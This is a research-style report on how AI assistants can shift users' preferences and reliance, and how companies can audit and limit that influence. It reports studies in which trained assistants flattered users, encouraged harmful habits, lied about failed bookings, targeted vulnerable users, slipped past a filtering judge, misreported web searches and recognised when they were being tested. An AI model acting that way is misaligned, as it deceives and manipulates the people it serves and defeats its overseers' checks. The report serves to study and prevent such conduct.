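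Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were well below average only where the transcript showed, usually through the user's expressed regret, that the user had acted or judged against their own values. Ratings were still above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

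In a separate test, the researchers generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of deference. A reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness then picked the best answer to each prompt. Picking from more answers neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of chosen answers that took over the user's judgment. Designers therefore can't count on an ordinary reward model to discourage reliance, and need the penalty to do so.

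### Surveys, withdrawal and a second adviser

A company that wants to measure reliance can combine three procedures, each of which covers a weakness in the others.

**Repeated surveys.** The company asks a panel of volunteers the dependence and problematic-use questions before they first use the assistant, then every week, then every month. A randomly chosen group gets a different activity instead of the assistant. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a similar design, assigning people to three weeks of either the companion app Replika or word games, then checking four weeks later who was still using each. The company should also send a short final survey to people who leave the panel, because they matter as much as those who stay.

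**Withdrawal tests** adapt the experiments that paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram. A random group of consenting users gives up the assistant for, say, two weeks, and the company also records their distress and how well they do tasks they used to hand over to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the prospect of losing the model seems to have raised distress, so the company should survey users both when they learn of the removal and after it.

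Measuring reliance through performance requires two comparisons. Suppose users scored 70 out of 100 on a household budgeting task before they had the assistant, 85 with it and 60 after losing it, while people who never had it went from 70 to 72. The drop from 85 to 60 mostly shows that the assistant was useful. The 12-point gap between the users' final score and that of people who never had the assistant is the skill the users lost or failed to gain.

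Taking the assistant away to measure reliance can harm users. Sharma and colleagues describe people who asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the patterns of heavy reliance, the users had no working support from anyone else. The company should exclude such users, offer help and let anyone end the test early.

**Choice tests with another adviser.** Participants answer questions that have known answers. They see their assistant's advice and can click to see advice from a doctor, a reference work or a rival AI. The assistant's advice is wrong on a random share of the questions, and the company tells participants so afterwards. The test measures how often participants open the second opinion, and how often they follow the assistant when it is right and when it is wrong.

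Suppose that in their first month people follow correct advice 85 per cent of the time and wrong advice 50 per cent. Six months later the figures are 90 and 80. People now follow the assistant more often overall and would probably report higher satisfaction, but they have become much worse at telling its good advice from its bad, as the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 35 points to 10.

These tests can also estimate k. The company would randomly give some users a warmer assistant for several months to raise their reliance, then show each user the same message in one of two framings. If one group has an average reliance of 0.2 and a framing effect of 2 points, and the other has an average reliance of 0.5 and an effect of 3 points, solving (1 + 0.5k)/(1 + 0.2k) = 1.5 gives k = 2.5. Detecting the 1-point difference between the effects would take about 12,800 people in each of the four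 combinations of assistant and framing, assuming a standard deviation of 20, so only a company with many users could run the test.

### When relying on the assistant is reasonable

One objection is that people are right to rely on good tools. Hardly anyone checks a calculator. Sharma and colleagues note that sailors lost the skill of navigating by the stars when they gained satellite positioning, and that patients reasonably defer to doctors. Attachment can have benefits too. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that a survey by Liu and colleagues linked attachment to AI companions with greater well-being, but also with a less clear sense of self.

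Checking the assistant less can be sensible. Suppose catching an error saves £10 and each check costs 20p of someone's time. If the assistant is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a check is worth 50p on average, so the user should make it. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, a check is worth only 10p and the user should stop. By this reasoning, reliance is warranted when it tracks the assistant's actual reliability on that kind of question and would fall if that reliability fell.

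Users' trust in an assistant can fail to match its reliability for two reasons. People may carry trust from one subject to another, as when someone who has had a hundred correct train times from the assistant lets it decide whether a friendship is worth keeping. The assistant's errors may also be systematic. Training on return visits can tilt its advice towards whatever brings the user back, and users who judge it by the errors they happen to notice would not detect that tilt.

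The choice tests can separate warranted from unwarranted reliance, because warranted reliance widens, or at least maintains, the gap between how often users follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Questionnaires can't do this, because a contented user of an excellent assistant and an isolated user of a flattering one could both report that they would miss it.

Penalising all reliance would therefore be a mistake, partly because the easiest way for a system to reduce reliance is to give worse answers. It makes more sense to penalise growth in the share of wrong advice that people follow. The preference-dynamics model should still include a user's total reliance, including warranted reliance, because an adviser's choice of words probably influences people more when they trust the adviser, whether or not the trust is deserved.

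The choice tests only work for questions with a right answer, and many questions people ask an assistant don't have one. For decisions such as leaving a job, the company can ask people six months later whether they stand by what they did, and compare their answers with those of a randomly chosen group whose assistant laid out the considerations but made no recommendation.

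## Checking whether a penalised assistant has shifted to unmeasured influence

Experiments on framing, timing, spillover and reliance measure how strongly each channel can affect people. A designer also needs to know whether a particular assistant, trained with an anti-manipulation penalty, has started using channels the penalty leaves out. The predicted shift alone can't show this, so the designer has to compare it with what happens to real users.

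### Comparing predicted shift with measured shift

The company first trains several versions of the assistant that differ only in the penalty's weight, λ, including one with λ at zero. It then runs the audit in five steps:

1. Write survey questions about the preferences that the assistant could gain by changing, and settle them before seeing any results.
2. Use the preference-dynamics model to predict how far each version will shift its users compared with the holdout, a randomly chosen group who keep an older or neutral version. Record the predictions.
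3. Randomly assign users to the versions and the holdout. Survey everyone at the start and again after, say, three months.
4. Subtract the holdout's average change from each group's average change. The result is the measured shift.
5. Subtract the predicted shift from the measured shift, and see how this gap changes as λ rises.

The measurements have to come from surveys or from choices people make outside the assistant. If the company used the model's own choice rule to infer preferences from clicks, the model's errors could appear on both sides of the comparison and hide the gap.

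Suppose the results, in points out of 100, are:

| λ | Predicted shift | Measured shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

Between the first row and the last, the predicted shift falls by 95 per cent and the measured shift by 6 per cent. The assistant is therefore influencing people through something the model omits. The gap in the first row means little by itself, since the model may always miss one point of influence from the assistant's usual tone. But the gap grows with the penalty, which suggests that training has moved influence into channels the penalty does not cover, as happens when channels are substitutes. If the measured shift had fallen to 1.2 in the last row, the gap would have stayed at 1.0, and the penalty would have reduced influence through content without moving it to other channels.

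The simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows no sign of a shift to unmeasured influence. A policy's distance from the random-slate path is its engagement minus its random-slate score. For policies trained inside the learned model, the distance estimated with that model was 5.0 without the penalty and 1.4 with it, while the true distances were 8.2 and 1.1. The estimates were inaccurate, but the true distance fell along with the estimated one, as it should when slates are the only channel of influence.

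### Innocent causes of a gap

A prediction can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to omitted channels. The nearest published equivalent of this audit predicts a model's replies, not its effect on users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often new versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with the previous version, had the new version write the next reply, and used automated graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic.

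When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they did no better on average than assuming that no rate would change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

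To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in production, so any difference in the rates came from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it added, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

A company auditing a preference penalty can split the gap between predicted and measured shift in a similar way, by running the preference-dynamics model on the simulated conversations before release and on the real ones afterwards. Suppose that for the version with λ at 1, the model predicts a shift of 1.0 from the simulated conversations and 1.4 from the real ones, and the measured shift is 4.6. Then 0.4 points of the gap come from differences between simulated and real conversations, and the other 3.2 come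 from the step that turns conversations into preferences, where an omitted channel would have its effect.

Part of those 3.2 points may not come from a shift to unmeasured influence. In the earlier example of omitted-variable bias, a model estimated 1.8 points of shift per unit of content instead of 1. If the penalty removes one unit of content and the wording stays the same, the predicted shift falls by 1.8 and the measured shift by 1. This creates a gap of 0.8 even though training hasn't moved any influence into framing, which the model omits.

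Other innocent causes have their own checks:

| Cause | Effect on the audit | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy rarely showed the content that the new one favours | The prediction is wrong in either direction | Show a random group that content in plain wording and compare the shift with the prediction |
| More people leave one version than another | The remaining users are no longer comparable | Survey everyone assigned to a version, including those who left |
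| News or the season changes opinions | Every group shifts | Run all the groups and the holdout over the same weeks |
| The company updates the product during the test | The shift mixes two causes | Postpone updates, or give them to every group |
| Users influence people in the holdout | The measured shift is too small | Assign whole towns to a version |
| Users learn something true | The shift is real but may be welcome | Check the assistant's claims, and ask users later whether they stand by the change |

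Product updates can greatly affect how often a model misbehaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within a single release than between consecutive releases. They caution that changes to the model's standing instructions during a release may explain some of the variation within releases.

### Finding the channel

If the gap remains after these checks, the designer can locate the channel by taking channels out of the policy's control one at a time. A second language model can rewrite each reply in plain wording while keeping its claims. The designer can randomise the hour of each notification, and the company can switch off the assistant's memory. The policy has to stay frozen throughout, because further training could shift the influence again.

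The company can test every channel in one experiment by tossing a coin for each user and channel to decide whether that channel is fixed or free. With four channels this produces 16 combinations. Every user contributes to all four comparisons, so the test needs no more people than a test of one channel. If the shift averages 4.6 points with the wording free and 2.1 with it fixed, and fixing any other channel changes it by less than 0.3, the wording accounts for about 2.5 points.

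Fixing one channel at a time can make two channels look unimportant when either is enough to influence someone. Suppose the shift is 4.0 points with warm wording alone, 4.0 with personal memories alone, 4.6 with both and 0.8 with neither. Fixing either one removes only 0.6 points, but fixing both removes 3.8. The coin-toss design can reveal this because it includes people with both fixed, though detecting an interaction between two channels takes about four times as many users as detecting an equally large effect of one. If a large shift remains when every listed channel is fixed, the list is missing something.

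Rewriting also has side effects. Plain replies may be duller, so people may use the assistant less and their preferences may shift less as a result. Another group should therefore get replies that the second model has rephrased without changing their tone, to separate the effect of tone from that of rewriting.

Scripted conversations would be cheaper than trials with users, but their results are less trustworthy. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of standard evaluation conversations as tests and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. The audit should run during ordinary use, with the survey outside the chat so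 that the assistant can't tell who is taking part.

### Training on simulated users' approval

No one appears to have published an audit of whether an assistant trained with a preference-dynamics penalty has shifted to unmeasured influence. The closest experimental evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), which examines what an assistant learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. Companies like this kind of feedback because it is free, and some already train on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on "Love" reactions to Meta AI's replies and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

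Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They trained the assistant to produce more of the first and fewer of the second, then repeated the process with the new version. They used four settings:

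| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Help with bookings, using a tool that failed | Not hearing about the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
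| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic, since booking tools don't normally fail every time. They also recognised that most people seeking help with an addiction would not reward encouragement to continue, so they repeated the therapy setting with only a minority of exploitable users.

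Even when only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful replies, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background notes and behaved properly with almost everyone else. In one comparison, an assistant trained with 10 per cent exploitable users received the same message with two different sets of notes. The message came from a man three days off methamphetamine who was tempted to use it again. The assistant encouraged him to take some when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, and urged him not to when they described him as willing to examine his addiction.

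The assistant could also use a cue unrelated to gullibility. When the exploitable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, it learned to target people who liked red. In another test, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent with the rest.

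Public tests mostly failed to detect this behaviour. The researchers ran two tests for flattery and one for toxic language, and training often left the scores unchanged even when every simulated user was exploitable. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the scores in the therapy setting matched those of the original model. This makes sense because a general test is unlikely to contain the cue that triggers the behaviour.

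Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings than in others. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the assistant from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. This is the clearest example of the behaviour the audit looks for, because the assistant could still earn the reward for hiding the failure and found a way to do so that the judge often missed.

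The experiment has important limits as evidence about penalties:

- It tested no preference-dynamics penalty.
- All the users were simulations.
- The main model had only 8 billion parameters, though the researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion.

The researchers also call the behaviour "feedback gaming", because the assistant exploits what users already reward rather than giving them new preferences. The results therefore support the prediction that an assistant will learn unguarded ways to earn approval through training, but they don't show how much these would change what real people want.

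### Later studies of targeting

Studies from 2026 have tested newer models and real people, though not a preference penalty. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote the option that the model would not otherwise recommend. In one example, an airline wanted a customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Each customer message disclosed a vulnerability, such as being very short of money, or stated the opposite. The researchers then calculated

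τ = (e₁ − e₀ for vulnerable customers) − (e₁ − e₀ for the others)

where e₁ is the share of replies that use the customer's situation to promote the company's option when the assistant has the instruction, and e₀ is the share when it doesn't. A positive τ means that the instruction leads the assistant to exploit vulnerable customers in particular.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option. Among the nine open models, τ was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money, 6.7 for anxious customers and −3.4 for those who admitted knowing little about the subject. There was no effect for customers with nobody to talk to. Vulnerability therefore doesn't always lead to exploitation. The models were given their goal by an instruction, so the results don't confirm that training on approval makes these models target vulnerable people.

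The method would still be useful in an audit. Without involving users, a company could send matched pairs of messages to the versions with and without the penalty, and check whether the difference between the replies in each pair is larger for the penalised version. But the classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained to detect exploitative replies did worse on vulnerabilities absent from their training data. An auditor who prepared for money worries and anxiety could miss an assistant that targets bereaved people.

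Such counts can't replace the surveys. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of 10,101 people cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

### When only a few users shift

If an assistant targets a small minority, the average shift in the audit can be too small to detect. Suppose the penalised assistant moves 2 per cent of its users by 10 points and doesn't affect the rest, so the average shift is 0.2 points. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, detecting that shift takes 16 × 625/0.04, or 250,000 people per group, by the rule given for the framing experiments, n ≈ 16σ²/δ². The smallest shift that an audit with 5,000 people per group could reliably detect is about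 1.4 points, seven times the actual average, so the company would probably report that the assistant had no effect.

If the company can identify the vulnerable users in advance, it can look for the full 10 points among them. That takes 16 × 625/100, or 100 vulnerable users per group. Since 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, the company can find them by screening about 5,000 people per group, a fiftieth of the number required without screening. If a share p of users is vulnerable, a perfect screen multiplies the number of people to recruit by p.

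A real screen makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of vulnerable users and 5 per cent of the others. Only about a quarter of the people it flags are vulnerable, so the average shift among flagged users is about 2.5 points. The company would then need about 1,650 flagged users per group, which means screening roughly 25,000 people per group. This is still a tenth of the number the audit would need without a screen. The company has to screen people before assigning them to versions, because otherwise an assistant that makes people more dependent would change who is flagged.

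Deciding what to screen for is harder. The obvious questions, about loneliness or debt, may not match the cue the assistant has learned, as the test with favourite colours shows. It may be better for the company to search its conversations for groups of users whom the penalised version treats differently than the unpenalised version does, then survey those groups. A search through hundreds of groups will turn up some differences by chance, so the company should search one half of its data and check the results in the other.

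### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also miss a problem that affects far more than 2 per cent of its users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

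OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used its memory of users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

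The tests before release gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked flattery. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of the process. It released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

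The A/B tests had little chance of catching the problem because they measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such tests. A survey of whether users had become more certain of their own views, or more willing to act on impulse, would have been a more independent check. The incident involved no preference penalty, so it isn't an example of influence moving from one channel to another. The company itself gave this explanation, about a week after the release.

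By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should discourage flattery that people tire of, but it may not discourage reliance, since a dependent user can stay satisfied for months.

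In its later, longer account, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for flattery to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. By 2026, its researchers had developed the forecasts of misbehaviour described above. They included Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who had also worked on the 2024 study of simulated users. The forecasts are based on grading one reply at a time. They can show that a new model misbehaves more often than the last one, but they don't measure the people who read its replies.

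## Choosing a remedy

Suppose an audit shows that wording accounts for 2.5 of the 4.6 points by which a penalised assistant shifts its users. The company could add wording to the preference-dynamics model, penalise the shift it measures in surveys, stop optimising the wording in training, remove the reward for changing users, or limit how far the assistant may depart from a policy the company trusts. Each remedy suits some gaps in the inventory better than others. The gaps include actions nobody records, such as framing and timing; mediators nobody models, such as mood and reliance; and outcomes outside the company's data, such as a quarrel with a sister.

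### Adding the channel to the model

If the model has a variable for framing, more framing raises the predicted shift and therefore the penalty. In the earlier two-channel example, penalising content alone at λ = 1/2 raised harm from 8/3 to 3. If the model counts framing as well, the same λ cuts both kinds of influence from 2/3 to 1/3, and harm falls to 4/3.

The model first needs an estimate of how strongly framing affects preferences, and ordinary logs may contain no information about this. For example, suppose every notification went out at 9 a.m., and the model predicts a preference shift of a + g × hour. The logs then determine only the sum a + 9g, so a strong effect of the hour and no effect fit them equally well.

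The same thing happens when framing always moves in step with content. Suppose the old policy used 0.8 units of framing for every unit of content, and users who received one unit of content shifted by 1.8 points. Three very different models fit these logs perfectly:

| Effect of a unit of content | Effect of a unit of framing | Forecast for the logged users | Forecast if framing rises from 0.8 to 2 |
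|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Collecting more logs of the same kind won't separate the three. Carroll and colleagues hoped in 2022 that real logs would come from many different policies, and large companies have logs from many versions of a product. But those versions may all share a house style, and the company may have run them in different months. Randomising the wording and the hour is more dependable.

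A company can limit how many people see experimental wording by giving it to 1 per cent of users instead of half. The test then needs about 25 times as many users in total for the same precision, but only half as many people see the wording. A large company can easily run a test that large, while a small one may have to accept the even split.

The model can take in the full text of each message instead of its topic and stance, so it doesn't need a label for every tactic. This is an easy change because most chat services already store the text. Randomised wording is still necessary, because the old policy may have sent the warmest replies to lonely users, whose views might have changed anyway.

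This remedy works best for unrecorded actions. To measure mood and reliance, the company also needs repeated reports from a panel of users, and to measure effects on other people, it needs to survey those people. However, the penalty may shift the assistant's influence from framing to another omitted channel, and training will tend to favour wordings whose effect the model underestimates, especially wordings unlike any in the experiment. The company therefore has to repeat the randomised test on the new assistant's own replies.

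### Penalising what surveys measure

The company can instead subtract the shift it measures in real users, using the same surveys and holdout as in the audit. It doesn't have to list the channels, because the surveys can detect a shift whether it came from a slanted description or a badly timed notification. The company can also ask users about mood, reliance and evenings out, so this remedy can cover all the omissions in the inventory. Effects on other people are the hardest to include, because measuring them requires randomising whole towns or households.

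The main drawbacks are delay and noise. Surveying people after three months allows four corrections a year, and the company may have replaced the assistant before the results arrive. Surveying them after a week would be faster, but it would overstate influence that fades and understate influence that grows as people come to rely on the assistant.

Survey ratings are too noisy to train on reply by reply. If one reply moves a user by 0.02 points and ratings have a standard deviation of 25, detecting its effect would take 25 million people per group. Developers can use surveys only to compare whole versions of the assistant, for example to choose λ or to decide whether to block a release.

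Choosing the version with the smallest measured shift adds another bias, because that measurement is likely to be too low. Suppose ten versions all shift users by 3 points, and the company surveys 5,000 users of each. By chance, the version that looks best will appear to shift them by only about 2.5 points. The company should therefore measure that version again on new users before relying on the figure.

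Developers can also game a survey without intending to. If they repeatedly choose the version with the smallest measured shift, they favour assistants that influence people on subjects the survey leaves out, or that drive away the users whose answers would show the largest shifts. Keeping some questions out of the penalty helps to detect the first problem, and surveying everyone assigned to a version, including those who left, reduces the second.

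Asking users whether they are happy with how they have changed is especially easy to game. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it ends up supporting her unhealthy diet. Alice is truly satisfied and would say in a survey that she approves of the change. Asking instead how much she values healthy eating, and comparing her group's answers with the holdout group's, could reveal what the assistant had done.

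Surveys can also change the preferences they measure. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. Surveying the holdout in the same way removes most of this effect from the comparison. Another group that answers only the final survey would show whether the first survey made people more or less open to the assistant's influence.

### Taking choices away from the optimiser

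An assistant can't learn to influence users through a choice that training doesn't control. The assistant can give the same short reply to every goodbye, users can choose what time they get notifications, and developers can leave clicks, return visits and time spent out of the reward. These changes don't require a model of the user. They work best for unrecorded actions, but they can also protect a mediator if they block the main route to it.

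Fixed wording works worst where people want an assistant to adapt. A standard paragraph about funeral arrangements, for example, may suit one bereaved person and hurt another. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* lists style, tone and length as "clearly appropriate" to personalise because they mainly affect the user, but it requires safeguards for emotionally charged contexts and vulnerable people. For a designer worried about manipulation, this category is too broad, because tone is one of the main ways to influence someone through wording. One compromise is to let users choose a tone in their settings, rather than have training select the tone that earns the most reward.

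Random timing removes the incentive to find weak moments, but some messages will still arrive at those moments. In the earlier example, a notification about a subscription shifted users by 1.4 points at noon and 3.4 at one in the morning. Choosing between the two hours at random gives an average shift of 2.4 points, which is worse than always sending it at noon. The company should randomise only among hours it considers harmless. A separate program must also decide whether to send anything, because an assistant that chooses the day can still choose one when the user is lonely.

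Leaving engagement out of the reward is the broadest remedy, because it weakens the incentive to use any channel that works by bringing people back, including ones nobody has thought of. But it doesn't remove the incentive to seek approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that even paid raters who compare finished answers can be swayed by flattery, an authoritative tone or missing information. A product team can also still select for engagement by releasing whichever version has the best retention.

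Developers might keep engagement in the reward but have the system optimize only for the next step, so that it gains nothing from changing the user slowly. In a simple example by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates every later one at +100, so the total becomes positive at the third step. A system that optimizes only for the next step would not expose him.

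A short horizon doesn't stop influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait. It can even encourage clickbait, because users lose trust in the platform only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Removing the credit for changing the user

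The method of Farquhar and colleagues leaves the assistant free to choose but gives it no credit for rewards that it earns by changing the user. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as with a person's political beliefs. Their path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate variables had stayed on the course they would have taken under a default action. If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate variables, the objective is the expected value of

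U(a, Z under ā)

instead of U(a, Z under a).

They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path. Pushing the person into the river carries no penalty, so an ordinary agent does that and takes the short way.

The researchers then treat the person's position as delicate and fix it at "on the path" when they score the agent's plans. Under this scoring, the short way is always blocked and earns nothing, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. A penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked here. The method is meant for cases such as political opinion, where nobody can write down the right penalty.

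The agent still adapts to events. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the shorter route. When the agent acted at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took advantage of this, earning 1.43 on average. Likewise, an assistant trained this way would respond to a user who was upset, but training would not reward it for having upset them.

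Their second experiment used an existing simulation of content recommendation. A set of recommenders learned to predict which of ten kinds of article each of ten kinds of user would click. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and users who clicked then visited more often. Every ten steps, the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst, which rewarded recommenders for making their users loyal and predictable.

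Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and calculated the scores for this replacement step as if preferences had followed a default course. They tried three defaults: the user's initial preferences, a simple rule for how preferences usually develop, and the preferences the user would develop under random recommendations. The third worked slightly better. All three slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

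None of them stopped the drift. Accurate recommenders show people the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation repetition alone strengthens an interest. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. A company using the method would therefore still need to measure how much its users change.

Loyalty kept changing at about the same rate as before, as the researchers intended. They assumed that trying to change people's preferences is wrong but winning their loyalty with good service is fine. The same assumption would leave a chat assistant free to influence how much people rely on it, since loyalty in the simulation is how often people come back. The company could treat reliance as delicate too, but the assistant would then get no credit for trust it won by giving good answers.

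The same difficulty is greater for beliefs. A correct answer about train times earns a thumbs-up by changing what the user believes. Protecting all beliefs removes the assistant's incentive to inform users, while protecting none lets it gain by misleading them. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

The method suits unmodelled mediators best. It has an advantage over a penalty here because the designer lists the states that the assistant should not exploit, rather than every tactic that might affect them. If the designer protects mood, a guilt-inducing goodbye and a midnight notification both lose any reward they earn through mood, even if nobody anticipated either tactic.

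This advantage depends on knowing the protected state. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues extend the method to variables that the agent can't observe. The objective must block the paths through these variables too, so the agent can no longer calculate it, but a designer who knows the unobserved state can. For the phone assistant, the company could keep mood out of the assistant's inputs, but it would need a measure of mood that covers each way mood affects the reward.

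The company would also need a simulator of its users. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish how much reward an action would have earned if the user's mood had followed its default course, because nobody can observe the same evening with and without the change in mood. A simulator can run both versions of the evening, but if it leaves out mood, the calculation will again omit the assistant's effect on mood.

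### Limiting how much preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran propose a cap on influence instead of a price for it. Let π be the assistant's policy, π₀ a baseline policy and θₜ the user's preferences at time t. They define the gap between the two as

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where d is a measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and Δ(t) must stay below a limit δ at every step. The baseline depends on the context. It might be minimal intervention for a news app, but a human tutor for educational software.

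They intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap at each moment, so it restricts a slow drift as strictly as a sudden jump. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of 2 points that persists for 50 weeks uses 100 units of the budget, while a shift of 10 points that disappears after five weeks uses 50. Counting persistence this way seems right, but a designer who also wants to limit speed should cap how much the gap changes from one step to the next.

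Whether the cap covers omitted channels depends on how the company obtains θ. If a content-only model estimates it, two policies that differ only in framing have a gap of zero, so the cap misses framing, as the penalty does. For preferences that nobody can observe, Kanwal and Tran suggest instead comparing what people would do in a fixed situation. If users of both policies chose from the same menu, and the assistant had no part in writing it, the gap would include any influence on their choices, whether through framing, timing or another route.

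The distance still leaves several things out:

- It compares averages, so if the company estimates them over a group, opposite shifts in different users cancel out.
- It covers preferences only. Kanwal and Tran keep beliefs in a separate variable with its own constraint, which forbids the assistant to increase factual error. Mood and reliance need constraints of their own unless the designer includes them in θ.
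- Influence that the baseline shares with the assistant cancels out, as in a comparison where both groups see the same persuasive style.

A cap also doesn't distinguish one kind of influence from another. Influence below the limit is not penalized, so the assistant can use the entire limit on whichever kind brings the most reward.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A different limit applies to what the assistant writes. Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the assistant's possible replies have moved from those of a starting model. For a given prompt it is

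D = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

summed over all possible replies y. Its usual purpose is to prevent reward hacking, but it should also bear on influence, because a change of framing is a change in which replies are likely.

This limit restricts influence through channels that nobody has listed, provided the assistant can affect a user only through its messages. If D is the total divergence between the two policies over all the messages sent to that user, then by Pinsker's inequality the average of any rating from 0 to 100 can differ between the policies by at most 100√(D/2) points. This holds for ratings of taste, mood or reliance, and requires no model of the user.

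The guarantee is too weak to rely on at the limits developers would need. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 point, D must be no more than 0.0002. For someone who reads 25 messages a week for twelve weeks, this allows less than a millionth per message, which would leave the assistant almost identical to the starting model. Once D reaches 2, the inequality allows a difference of 100 points, so it no longer limits the influence. The true influence will usually be far below the bound, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that.

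The KL penalty also depends on how much the text changes, regardless of the effect on people. If the starting model adds "before you go, I want to say one more thing" to one goodbye in a hundred, and the trained assistant always adds it, the divergence for that reply is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the assistant adds it only for the most susceptible 2 per cent of users, the average over everyone is about 0.09. A harmless improvement in style that adds 0.05 per word to the divergence adds 10 over a 200-word reply. A penalty loose enough to allow the better style would easily allow the targeting.

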